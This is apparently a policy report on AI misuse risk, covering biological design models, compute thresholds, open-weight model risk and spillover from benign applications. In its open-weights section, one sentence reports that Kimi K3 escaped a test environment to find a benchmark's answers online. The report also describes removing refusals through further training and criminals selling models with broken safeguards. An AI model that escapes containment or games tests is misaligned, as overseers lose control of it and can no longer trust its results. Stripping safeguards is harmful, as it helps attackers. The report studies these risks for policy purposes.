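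The argument about data is the strongest part of the case. AlphaFold had an ideal training set because scientists had spent decades measuring what it needed to predict. No similar dataset exists for how viruses behave. Public databases hold more than 15 million genomes of the COVID-19 virus, but laboratories have measured traits such as immune escape for only a small fraction of them. The harmless viruses that doctors use for gene therapy have some of the best data, yet developers still need repeated rounds of laboratory testing to change which cells these viruses enter.

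Peppin and colleagues add that biology data is expensive to produce and often belongs to companies, so progress may be slower and less regular than for chatbots. They found no case of anyone using an AI biology tool to cause real harm. They also think that only governments or very skilled groups could use such tools to make a weapon, because the laboratory work requires expertise that software can't provide.

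Peppin and colleagues call this a future risk and say that dismissing it would be irresponsible. They argue that researchers too often test only a model's knowledge and pay too little attention to the other steps needed to carry out an attack.

### Replies to the sceptics

One of the National Academies' conclusions now looks out of date. The phage results appeared about six months after the report, and a phage is a virus. The researchers started from a known phage, so they arguably did not design one from scratch, and they did not design a human pathogen, which was the committee's real concern. Still, the report recommended that the government assess the risk of weapons if a model could "predictably" generate a new virus able to copy itself. A 5% success rate falls short of predictable, but it is close enough to justify starting that assessment.

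The argument about expertise has also weakened since Peppin and colleagues wrote in 2024, because general-purpose models can now run design tools for days without help. These models reduce the need for software expertise much more than the need for laboratory skill. In the trial of novices described earlier, chatbots did not clearly raise the number who finished the work.

Better design can add to the risk even though, as sceptics often point out, laboratory work is a bottleneck. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of designing a new pathogen that would work and a 2% chance of making whatever it designs. Its overall chance of success is 0.02%. If a better model raises the first chance to 20%, the overall chance rises to 0.4%, which is still small but 20 times as high. Laboratory work could also become less of a bottleneck, and the National Academies list better automated laboratories among the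 developments to watch.

A stronger argument for the sceptics is that most attackers would not need a new pathogen. Dangerous ones already exist, so for a group that could make a known virus, a design tool might only make the work harder and the result less certain. Design tools matter mainly for the rare group that is highly skilled and wants a pathogen worse than any found in nature. Such a group is unlikely to appear in any given year, but it would be the most able to cause an existential catastrophe.

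The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, is more worried than the National Academies. It presented experts with a fictional pandemic in which attackers had used AI and biotechnology. The findings were that such misuse was a plausible near-term risk, and that AI was lowering barriers to biological weapons and increasing the harm they could do. This kind of exercise is good for finding gaps in a government's response, but it provides less evidence about how likely an attack is, because its designers had already decided that the attack would succeed.

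### Vaccines and detection

The same models also help people defend against biological threats. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants would spread or escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. A government could use similar models to notice a dangerous variant earlier. Companies that make DNA to order can use AI to recognise harmful sequences that look unfamiliar, and the National Academies want more research on this.

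Defenders face the same bottleneck as attackers. Moderna settled on the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. A faster design tool would have saved very little time. Vaccine researchers told the National Academies that AI had sped up their design work but that large-scale testing remained essential. AI may help more before an outbreak, for example by designing vaccines that work against many related viruses.

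Whether the benefits outweigh the danger depends on the tool. Structure prediction helps thousands of laboratories and offers an attacker little. A model that could predict how easily an altered virus would spread might help a few vaccine laboratories, but it could help an attacker just as much. Developers could restrict such a model to laboratories whose identity and purpose they had checked.

### The lower computing threshold

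The United States briefly had a stricter reporting rule for biology models. President Biden's executive order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government, along with how they protected the models and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

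A common estimate of the computation used in training is six times the number of parameters times the amount of training data. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

The model's training compute is about 22 times the biology limit but only about a fiftieth of the general limit of 10^26. The general limit alone would not have covered the model, so the lower limit for biology made sense.

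It would still have missed other important models. Evo 1, which the phage researchers also used, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion letters. By the same formula, its training took about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, an eighth of the limit. Peppin and colleagues think computing thresholds are impractical for biology because useful tools need so little computation. They also point out that a developer could escape the definition by adding enough other data that the training data was no longer mainly biological.

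A rule based on training data and tested abilities would probably work better. For instance, it could require developers to report any model trained on human viruses, regardless of size. The United States has no such rule. The 2026 screening policy applies to DNA suppliers and their customers. The Congressional Research Service notes that a White House policy on dangerous research, issued in July, does not cover most purely computational work.

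### Judging the three tasks separately

Researchers have not shown that protein-structure prediction contributes directly to catastrophic risk. It contributes indirectly because protein-design tools build on it, but much of modern drug research also builds on it. Restricting structure predictors would greatly harm medicine and do little to hinder an attacker.

Protein design is a more serious concern than structure prediction. The evidence supports concern about toxins, which could kill many people in one place but could not start a pandemic. A toxin attack might pass California's threshold of 50 deaths and still fall far short of OpenAI's. Screening DNA orders is the best-tested response, and it protects against designs from both specialised tools and general-purpose models. Protein design could become more dangerous as general-purpose models take over work that now requires an expert, so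 developers should test models for this ability before releasing them.

Genome generation could lead to the worst outcome, because a genome can encode something that spreads. It is also the task on which current models are furthest from causing harm, since they have only been shown to work for phages. Developers have good reason to keep human viruses out of training data and to control access to models trained on them. A model that wrote working animal viruses, or produced a working phage in only a few attempts, would clearly justify stricter limits.

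## Do open weights make a model more dangerous?

The Arc Institute left human viruses out of Evo 2's training data, but once it had published the weights, it could not stop other researchers from training the model on those viruses. Every developer of an open-weight model gives up that control. Publishing the weights changes who can use a model's abilities, whether they can remove its safeguards, and whether the developer can withdraw the model, but it doesn't make the model more capable at biology or hacking.

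A company with a closed model runs it on its own computers, so it can check who its users are, filter their requests and close their accounts. People who download an open-weight model can run it without those filters and train it further to stop it refusing requests. The developer can take down the download page, but anyone who already has the file can keep it and pass it on.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, describes five kinds of safeguard: filtering the training data, training the model to behave well, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and testing it before release. Developers who release a model openly largely give up monitoring and access control, and the model's trained behaviour becomes easy to undo. They therefore have to rely mainly on filtering and testing, and must finish both before release.

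The danger of releasing a model's weights depends on what the model can do. If someone removes every refusal from a small model that makes mistakes in school chemistry, it will try to explain how to make a weapon but get it wrong. If someone did the same to a model like Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity, they would have a capable hacking tool that never refuses.

Size limits who can run the strongest open models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 19 Nvidia H100 chips costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most users would rent computers instead. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies specialising in hosting models know which models they run, so developers could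 work with them to watch for some kinds of misuse. Such monitoring would not stop a government or a rich criminal group with its own chips.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues argue that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, compared with closed models and older tools. They propose six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
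2. Estimate how large the risk already is without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though that doesn't make them wrong. The missing steps help explain why the debate kept repeating itself. One researcher would show that an open model could describe a dangerous pathogen, and another would reply that the same facts were on the internet.

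The answer can differ greatly between harms. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models, because people could adapt them to make sexual images of a particular person and run them on a laptop. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, but that rating needs to be reassessed.

### The steps applied to a cyberattack

Suppose a criminal gang uses an open model to break into hospitals' computers and hold their records for ransom. Gangs did this before language models existed, and attackers have long had software that searches for flaws automatically. Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one way in, while the hospital must protect every way in. Hospitals use several layers of security so that one flaw does not expose everything, and software companies pay outsiders who report flaws.

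In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws. There is now much stronger evidence of AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen such attacks increase since September. Attackers take software that security teams built to test their own defences and combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. The resulting agents are fast, thorough and cheap to run. Attackers reportedly used the most prominent of these tools, Artex, against the European Commission in October.

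The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. The marginal risk so far therefore comes from more frequent attacks that do familiar kinds of damage. That added risk can still be large. If attacks become five times as common and hospitals stop the same share, five times as many hospitals lose their records.

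It is harder to say how much of the increase is due to openness, because the NCSC's account groups open models with resold access to closed ones. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) adds that underground markets sell models with their safeguards broken, as well as AI-powered hacking services. Without open models, some gangs would switch to these. A fair comparison would therefore be with closed models in the form criminals can get them, which is less secure than the form their developers intend people to use.

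The fifth step, ease of defence, is somewhat reassuring. The NCSC thinks that good security practice would prevent nearly every attack it has seen, and that defenders can easily detect these noisy attacks, at least until someone builds a stealthier tool. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). For example, a gang can let an agent try anything, but a hospital would hesitate to let one disconnect a server that might hold patients' records.

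Kapoor and colleagues' low rating also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and use them. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* describes a test that challenges this assumption. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes in its code before users receive the update. In the test, the open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Software companies can respond by sending out updates sooner, but the test shows that a determined attacker with an open model could do more than the NCSC has observed.

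The low rating from 2024 no longer seems right for cyberattacks in general, though nobody has measured the increase well. Even some people sympathetic to open models have had doubts. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described the wave of serious software flaws made public in October as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise, but also saw the extra repair work as a sign that the system was working. A published flaw can lead to a repair as well as an attack, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of harm.

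### The steps applied to a pathogen

Suppose a small group with basic laboratory training uses an open model to grow and release a known virus. Much of the information they would need is already in published papers. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to such information compared with the internet. Existing defences include public health services, screening by DNA suppliers and the difficulty of the laboratory work.

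The evidence of marginal risk is mixed. In the trial described earlier, novices with mid-2025 chatbots did not clearly do better than novices with only the internet. But open models have improved since then. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and cyber tasks, and that it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. An attacker can therefore get capable advice from an open model without being refused. We don't yet know whether that advice is enough to get someone through the physical work.

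Defending against an increase in this risk would be harder than in the hospital case, because a vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software fix. Checks on DNA orders would still help, since they work equally well against users of open and closed models.

Cyberattacks and biological attacks call for different standards of proof. Criminals already use open models to attack computers, and most victims recover. Nobody has shown that an open model has helped anyone carry out a biological attack, but one successful attack could kill millions of people. Restricting a model on weaker evidence is reasonable when the harm would be that large, as long as there is some evidence that the model would help an attacker.

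Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of or weigh risks against benefits. It also leaves out AI takeover, so it is of little help with loss of control, where openness matters too. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, mentions that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online. The developer of a closed model can correct such behavior for everyone at once, but each person running a copy of an open model has to notice the problem and install a better version.

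Marginal risk can also change after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that later training can weaken a model's protections, so a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm the model could do. It also finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. A practical remedy for both problems is to decide in advance what would trigger a new test, such as a better way of adapting the model.

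### The US government's answer in 2024

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Department of Commerce to report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but did not show that restrictions would never be needed. The NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

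This was a sensible conclusion when the best open models were much weaker and no serious attacks were known to depend on them. The NTIA's assessment of the evidence is now more dated than its plan, because governments have reports of real attacks and tests of open models with considerable hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government considered a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open technology.

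The European Union already treats strong and weak open models differently. Its AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk.

### Testing the model an attacker would make

An ordinary safety test of an open model can mislead because an attacker does not have to use the version the developer tested. OpenAI tried to solve this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. For biology, OpenAI gave it tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

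The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its High threshold in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might slightly increase what open models can do in biology.

This is a good test because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, so the result is closer to a worst case than an outside test would have been. But it was a worst case for 2025, and the weights will still be available when someone invents a better training method or connects the model to better tools. OpenAI's comparison with other open models could also let small additions accumulate, as described earlier.

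Under OpenAI's method, if a deliberately altered version of a strong model crosses a dangerous threshold, the developer should not rely on the ordinary version's good behaviour as a reason to publish the weights.

### Leaving knowledge out of an open model

If users can undo a model's training to refuse, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For some, the researchers first removed documents from the training data about biological topics that could help someone make a weapon.

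The filtered models knew much less about those topics and did just as well on unrelated ones. Further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text did not fully undo the filtering, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail after much less. The main weakness was that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a request or by a search tool. Filtering therefore protects better against a user who doesn't know what to look for than against an expert with the right papers. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of what was missing.

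Moonshot tried something similar for hacking when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Constantin reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Moonshot compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
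| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, leaving about five-sixths of it. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Even if a developer deletes descriptions of attacks, a model with strong programming skills can often identify how a program might fail.

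The removal still served a purpose, because without it Kimi K3.1 Pro would have become the best open model on this test, ahead of DeepSeek's. As released, it solves fewer tasks than DeepSeek's model, which attackers could already download, so its marginal risk on this measure is small. However, the test is Moonshot's own, and an attacker might find Kimi better than DeepSeek's model at other parts of an attack.

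*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the open model did about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June in tests on three simulated computer networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

### How far behind are open models?

The usual way to measure the gap between open and closed models is to find when a closed model first reached the open model's score. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) did this with an index of general ability. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

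The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, which shrinks it again. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and has fallen further behind since. Raschka found that most major open models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release.

General ability may be a poor guide to dangerous ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October, put the cybersecurity gap between open-weight and frontier models at about twice Raschka's figure for Kimi. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. By December, AISI thought this gap had broadly held.

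| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

How far open models appear to lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions like those in a public test, so the private tests may better indicate how an open model would handle an unfamiliar target.

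### What can people do in three or six months?

If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, the lag is roughly the time before anyone can have that ability without the developer's safeguards. AISI describes this lag as advance notice. The developer gets somewhat more notice because it usually knows about the ability before it releases the model. If a company discovers the ability in January and releases the model with safeguards in March, an open equivalent appears in June with a three-month lag, or in September with a six-month lag.

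The value of that time depends on how quickly organisations repair their vulnerable systems. The figures below assume that they repair a fixed share of the remaining ones each month.

| Share repaired each month | Still vulnerable after 3 months | Still vulnerable after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 26% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% |

Another three months halves the number of vulnerable systems at organisations that fix flaws quickly, but makes much less difference at slower ones, such as power companies. Six months is also short for biology, where a new vaccine or a law on DNA screening usually takes longer. Governments would do better to start such work before a closed model reaches the dangerous level than to rely on the lag between closed and open models.

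*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that progress in open models has made it pointless to debate restricting Anthropic's best hacking models. Uren is right that restrictions on closed models cannot keep an ability away from criminals for long, so everyone has to prepare. But a delay is valuable if people use it to prepare. Martin wrote in September that software makers had released patches at record rates since June, when the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries warned about AI-assisted attacks. A six-month delay also gives defenders a much better model than attackers can download. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the defenders' model could complete tasks about three times as long.

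Keeping the closed model private for longer does not necessarily extend the delay, because open developers also make progress through their own research. It might slow them down if they learn partly from the closed model's answers. The surest way to gain more time is for every open developer to hold back their models too. If six companies could each publish an equally dangerous model, and each independently had an 80% chance of deciding not to, the chance that none of them published would be 26%.

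### The value of open models

Independent safety research depends heavily on open weights. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, need to see its internal activity as well as its answers. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of tools for examining its open Gemma 2 models, which outside researchers can use without asking the company to run each experiment. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, so other scientists cannot repeat studies that used them. A closed model's safety filters can also block legitimate research, for example on how toxic speech spreads.

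Much of the evidence about the dangers of open models exists because people could download them. For example, outsiders trained Evo 2 further, which they could not have done with a closed model without the developer's help.

Open weights also help defenders. A bank can use an open model to look for flaws in its own software without sending confidential code to another company. Language models can also improve older security tools. Kapoor and colleagues cite work in which language models helped a widely used program test more of a project's code.

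Open models also make it cheaper to compete with the largest companies. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of chip time, worth about $6 million at 2024 prices. Other companies could build on those models without paying that again. Mozilla describes uses that large companies might never have found profitable. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for Māori, and farmers in East Africa use a phone to diagnose diseased cassava plants offline.

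This competition could reduce catastrophic risk in two ways. It makes it harder for a few companies to decide for everyone else what AI may do. It also means fewer services depend on the same model, so a single fault is less likely to disrupt them all. But open models do little to reduce the power of the few companies that make advanced chips.

Most of Mozilla's examples do not require the strongest open models. A system that recognises a cassava disease poses no catastrophic risk, and a government could restrict models that can hack as well as Astra without affecting such a system. Safety research is the main exception, because a weak model may not show the behaviour that researchers most need to understand. Developers could give trusted researchers the weights of a strong model without publishing them, though the developers would then decide whom to trust.

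### Weighing the benefits against irreversibility

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights but cannot withdraw them afterwards. This favours waiting when the possible harm is very large, but not for every model. Suppose an open release would bring benefits worth $100 million a month, and six more months of testing would have a 1% chance of revealing a danger serious enough to cancel the release. Waiting costs $600 million in lost benefits, so it is worthwhile only if the harm it might prevent exceeds $60 billion ($600 million divided by 0.01).

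By this calculation, the developer should wait to avoid a harm of hundreds of billions of dollars, OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but not one of $1 billion, the figure in California's law. The invented numbers matter less than the comparison. The case for waiting also depends on what other developers do. If a rival publishes an equally capable model in the second month, the remaining four months of delay would prevent very little harm.

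A developer can recover some of the lost benefits by first offering the model through its own service, watching how people misuse it and publishing the weights later. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its service 12 days before it published the weights, too short a time to learn much about serious misuse. Several months would give outside testers time to try making the model dangerous and let defenders use it before attackers could run it without supervision.

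## Can a harmless application speed up dangerous AI?

An application that harms no one may still bring dangerous AI sooner, because the methods, chips and money behind a dangerous model often come from products that nobody would think of restricting. In this indirect effect, or spillover, work on the application improves something that other AI developers need. Those developers use it to build a dangerous system earlier than they otherwise could, which leaves governments and safety researchers less time to prepare.

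As with any indirect contribution, what matters is how much sooner the dangerous system arrives.

### Five channels of spillover

New methods spread most easily because researchers publish them and they are easy to copy. In a 2017 paper, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and tested it mainly on translation. Few people would have objected to better translation, and hardly anyone foresaw that the same design would lead to models that break into computers. Work on a harmless application can therefore greatly speed up dangerous AI. This would be hard to prevent, since a rule strict enough to stop the transformer would also have stopped much ordinary research.

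Gamers paid for much of the early hardware used in AI. Nvidia designed its graphics chips for them, and in 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used two of its gaming cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network. AlexNet's success turned much of the field towards neural networks. When chips are scarce, though, a popular application can take them away from more dangerous work. After OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said demand was "melting" the company's chips, and OpenAI temporarily limited use of the feature. In the longer run, such demand pays for more data centres, which can be used to train any kind of model.

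Training data collected for one AI system helps another only if it covers something the other needs to learn. Waymo's street recordings are of little use to a model learning chemistry or programming. Ordinary internet video is more widely useful, because a robot or a game-playing agent can learn from it how objects move.

Skilled people can carry their experience from one application to another, but they can't work on both at once. Andrej Karpathy helped found OpenAI, left in 2017 to lead Tesla's work on computer vision for driving, and returned to OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI went without his expertise for more than five years, then got him back with more experience.

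Investment is the hardest channel to trace. Altman said the 2025 image generator brought ChatGPT a million new users in one hour, and growth like that helps a company raise money, which it can spend on general-purpose models. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers applications far from core AI research, such as tools for automated negotiation. These might speed up AI by adding to the hype and attracting investment, but they would also slow it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small, but gives no measurements.

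### Video models that solve puzzles

Video generators are the strongest current case for spillover. Developers train them to produce realistic clips, but some have also picked up skills that nobody trained them for, much as language models learned to translate and summarise by predicting text.

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this at Google DeepMind with 18,384 generated videos. The researchers gave the company's Veo models a picture and an instruction, and the models made eight-second videos that began with the picture. In one test, the picture showed a maze, and a red circle had to slide along the path to a green one without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes within ten tries, while Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, solved 14%.

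That is fast progress, but the 78% counts a maze as solved if any of Veo 3's ten videos is correct. A model that succeeds on only about one try in seven could reach that figure. Specialised programs still did better on standard vision tasks such as finding the edges of objects. A language model also rewrites the user's instruction before Veo receives it, so some solutions probably came from the language model. Wiedemer and colleagues checked this for the mazes and found that a strong language model could not reliably solve them from the picture alone.

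Solving a small maze is far simpler than planning a cyberattack, and language models already reason much better about software. These results matter more for machines that have to act in physical space.

### Generated worlds as training grounds

A world model predicts what will happen after a given action. If its output is a video that responds to a user's controls, an agent can practise inside it as it would in a video game. Developers can then train agents without building each environment by hand or risking damage from a real robot's mistakes.

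Google DeepMind's Genie models generate virtual worlds from a description. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes using Genie 3 to train an agent built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. The agent looks at the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. One copy of Gemini set it tasks in generated city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and another scored its attempts from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on the scored attempts. It improved on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural scenes, where it had not trained.

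This is direct evidence that a generated world can make an agent more capable. The SIMA Team calls it preliminary, and the tasks mostly involved navigating to an object. Gemini also scored the agent's performance, so some of the gain might reflect behaviour that Gemini rates highly but that doesn't make the agent more successful.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) got a clearer result on a harder task in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their agent, Dreamer 4, had to find a diamond in the game Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. They trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded play, and the agent practised only inside that model. In the real game, it found a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long attempts and made an iron pickaxe, a necessary step on the way, in 29%. An agent based on Gemma 3, a model trained on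 text and pictures with far more data and computing power, made the pickaxe in 11%.

Part of Dreamer 4's advantage came from practising, but the agent trained to predict video did better even when both agents only imitated recorded players. The world model also learned most of what it needed from video alone. Given the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as when given the actions for all of them. If this holds outside Minecraft, developers could train agents using the enormous supply of internet video, which rarely comes with a record of people's actions.

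Robotics researchers are already trying this. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes models that predict both video and a robot's actions, and so start with physical knowledge learned from the internet. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) describes an Alibaba robot model that can produce training data, test a robot's behaviour and plan its actions. The survey *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) cites evidence that robots benefit mainly from learning to predict video during training, rather than from predicting the future as they act.

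But better-looking video does not guarantee a better agent. *World-in-World* (2025) tested whether world models helped agents complete tasks, and found that the models with the best visuals did not necessarily help the most. This is a reason for caution about Genie 4, which Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced in October with sound and more advanced physics (*Genie 4*, 2026). Google calls it a "key stepping stone" to artificial general intelligence, but TechRadar doubts that making convincing worlds amounts to understanding the real one (*Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*).

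So far, the agents trained this way walk through scenes, play games and move objects. The capabilities that developers track most closely, such as hacking and automated AI research, mostly involve text and code, so practice in generated scenes probably adds little to them. It is still conjecture that video models will lead to robots that can do delicate laboratory work, but such robots would strengthen the link to catastrophic risk, because a shortage of practical skill is one of the main barriers to biological weapons.

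### Driving systems and AlphaFold

With self-driving cars, the best-documented transfer is from general AI to driving. Waymo (2026) built its driving simulator on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the simulator can generate events that a car would almost never meet, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo attributes this to the knowledge Genie 3 gained from a very large and varied set of videos.

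Research on self-driving may in turn have helped general-purpose AI. The SIMA Team lists models of driving video from 2023 and 2025 among earlier work on world models. This shows that Google's researchers knew of the work, but not that Genie depended on it. Driving research could also have contributed experience with simulators or with processing vast amounts of video, but it is hard to name a general-purpose model that became more capable as a result.

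AlphaFold also drew more from general AI research than it has visibly contributed. Its 2020 version adapted attention, the transformer's central mechanism, to proteins. Its own advances have mostly helped other biology tools, including the protein-design software described earlier. Agents such as Claude can now operate some of those tools. This lets the agents do more but doesn't make them better at reasoning. AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which may have helped Google DeepMind attract money and staff, but nobody can say how much of either went into Gemini.

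| Application | Documented transfer | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The transformer, now used in nearly all language models | None needed |
| Video games | Chips for early neural networks, and places to train agents | Skills learned in games will transfer to robots |
| Video generation | Better agents in games and simulated scenes | Robots able to do skilled laboratory work |
| Driving | Early world models of real streets | Faster progress in general-purpose AI |
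| Protein structure | Methods and data for other biology tools | Money and talent for general-purpose AI |

### Questions for a research project

Researchers can look for spillover before they start a project. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, wrote a questionnaire for people who work on AI safety, because even safety research can make AI more capable. They call this side effect a "capabilities externality". Of the 15 questions, eight concern how the work would make future AI safer, and one invites any other comments. The remaining six deal with spillover. In short, they ask:

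- How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities?
- How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks?
- Does it make progress on tasks that ordinary AI research already pursues?
- Does it help with general goals, such as prediction, planning, efficiency or self-improvement?
- Among humans, does general intelligence or education strongly predict skill at the task?
- Does any gain in safety come from making AI more capable?

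One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's worked examples is a project that tested whether agents behave morally in text adventure games. To finish the experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers made the language model GPT-2 generate text more efficiently, which could help anyone who used the model. Hendrycks and Mazeika recorded this as a contribution to general capabilities, but a small one, because other tools offered similar speed-ups.

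Most of the six questions also work for ordinary applications. Driving does fairly well on the question about human intelligence, since most adults can learn to drive whatever their education. A video generator does worse overall, because "generation" is on the full list of general goals and Veo shows some ability to plan. But a driving system also plans, and few applications would get through the list without a "yes". The questionnaire is good for getting researchers to look for side effects they had not considered. But it doesn't measure how large those effects are, and the people answering it usually want the project to go ahead.

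### Measuring the overlap with general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to quantify a related problem. The title is their word for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. They examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and adjusted each test to have the same average and spread. A model that does well on one such test usually does well on the others. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the set of weights that best captures this shared pattern. The general score for model *i* is then:

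Capabilities score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Here *B* is the table of adjusted scores and *PC₁* is the list of weights. The resulting score accounted for about 71% of the differences between models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and by a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A result of 100% means the order is the same, and 0% means there is no relationship.

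| Comparison, 2024 | Correlation |
|---|---|
| General score and MT-Bench, which grades conversations | 78.7% |
| General score and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better answer | 62.1% |
| Average pair of capability tests | 67.5% |
| Students' mathematics scores on two US college entrance exams, the SAT and ACT | 81.5% |

Researchers often used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. Scores on both benchmarks correlated with the amount of computation used in training, which suggests that a company could raise them just by training a larger model.

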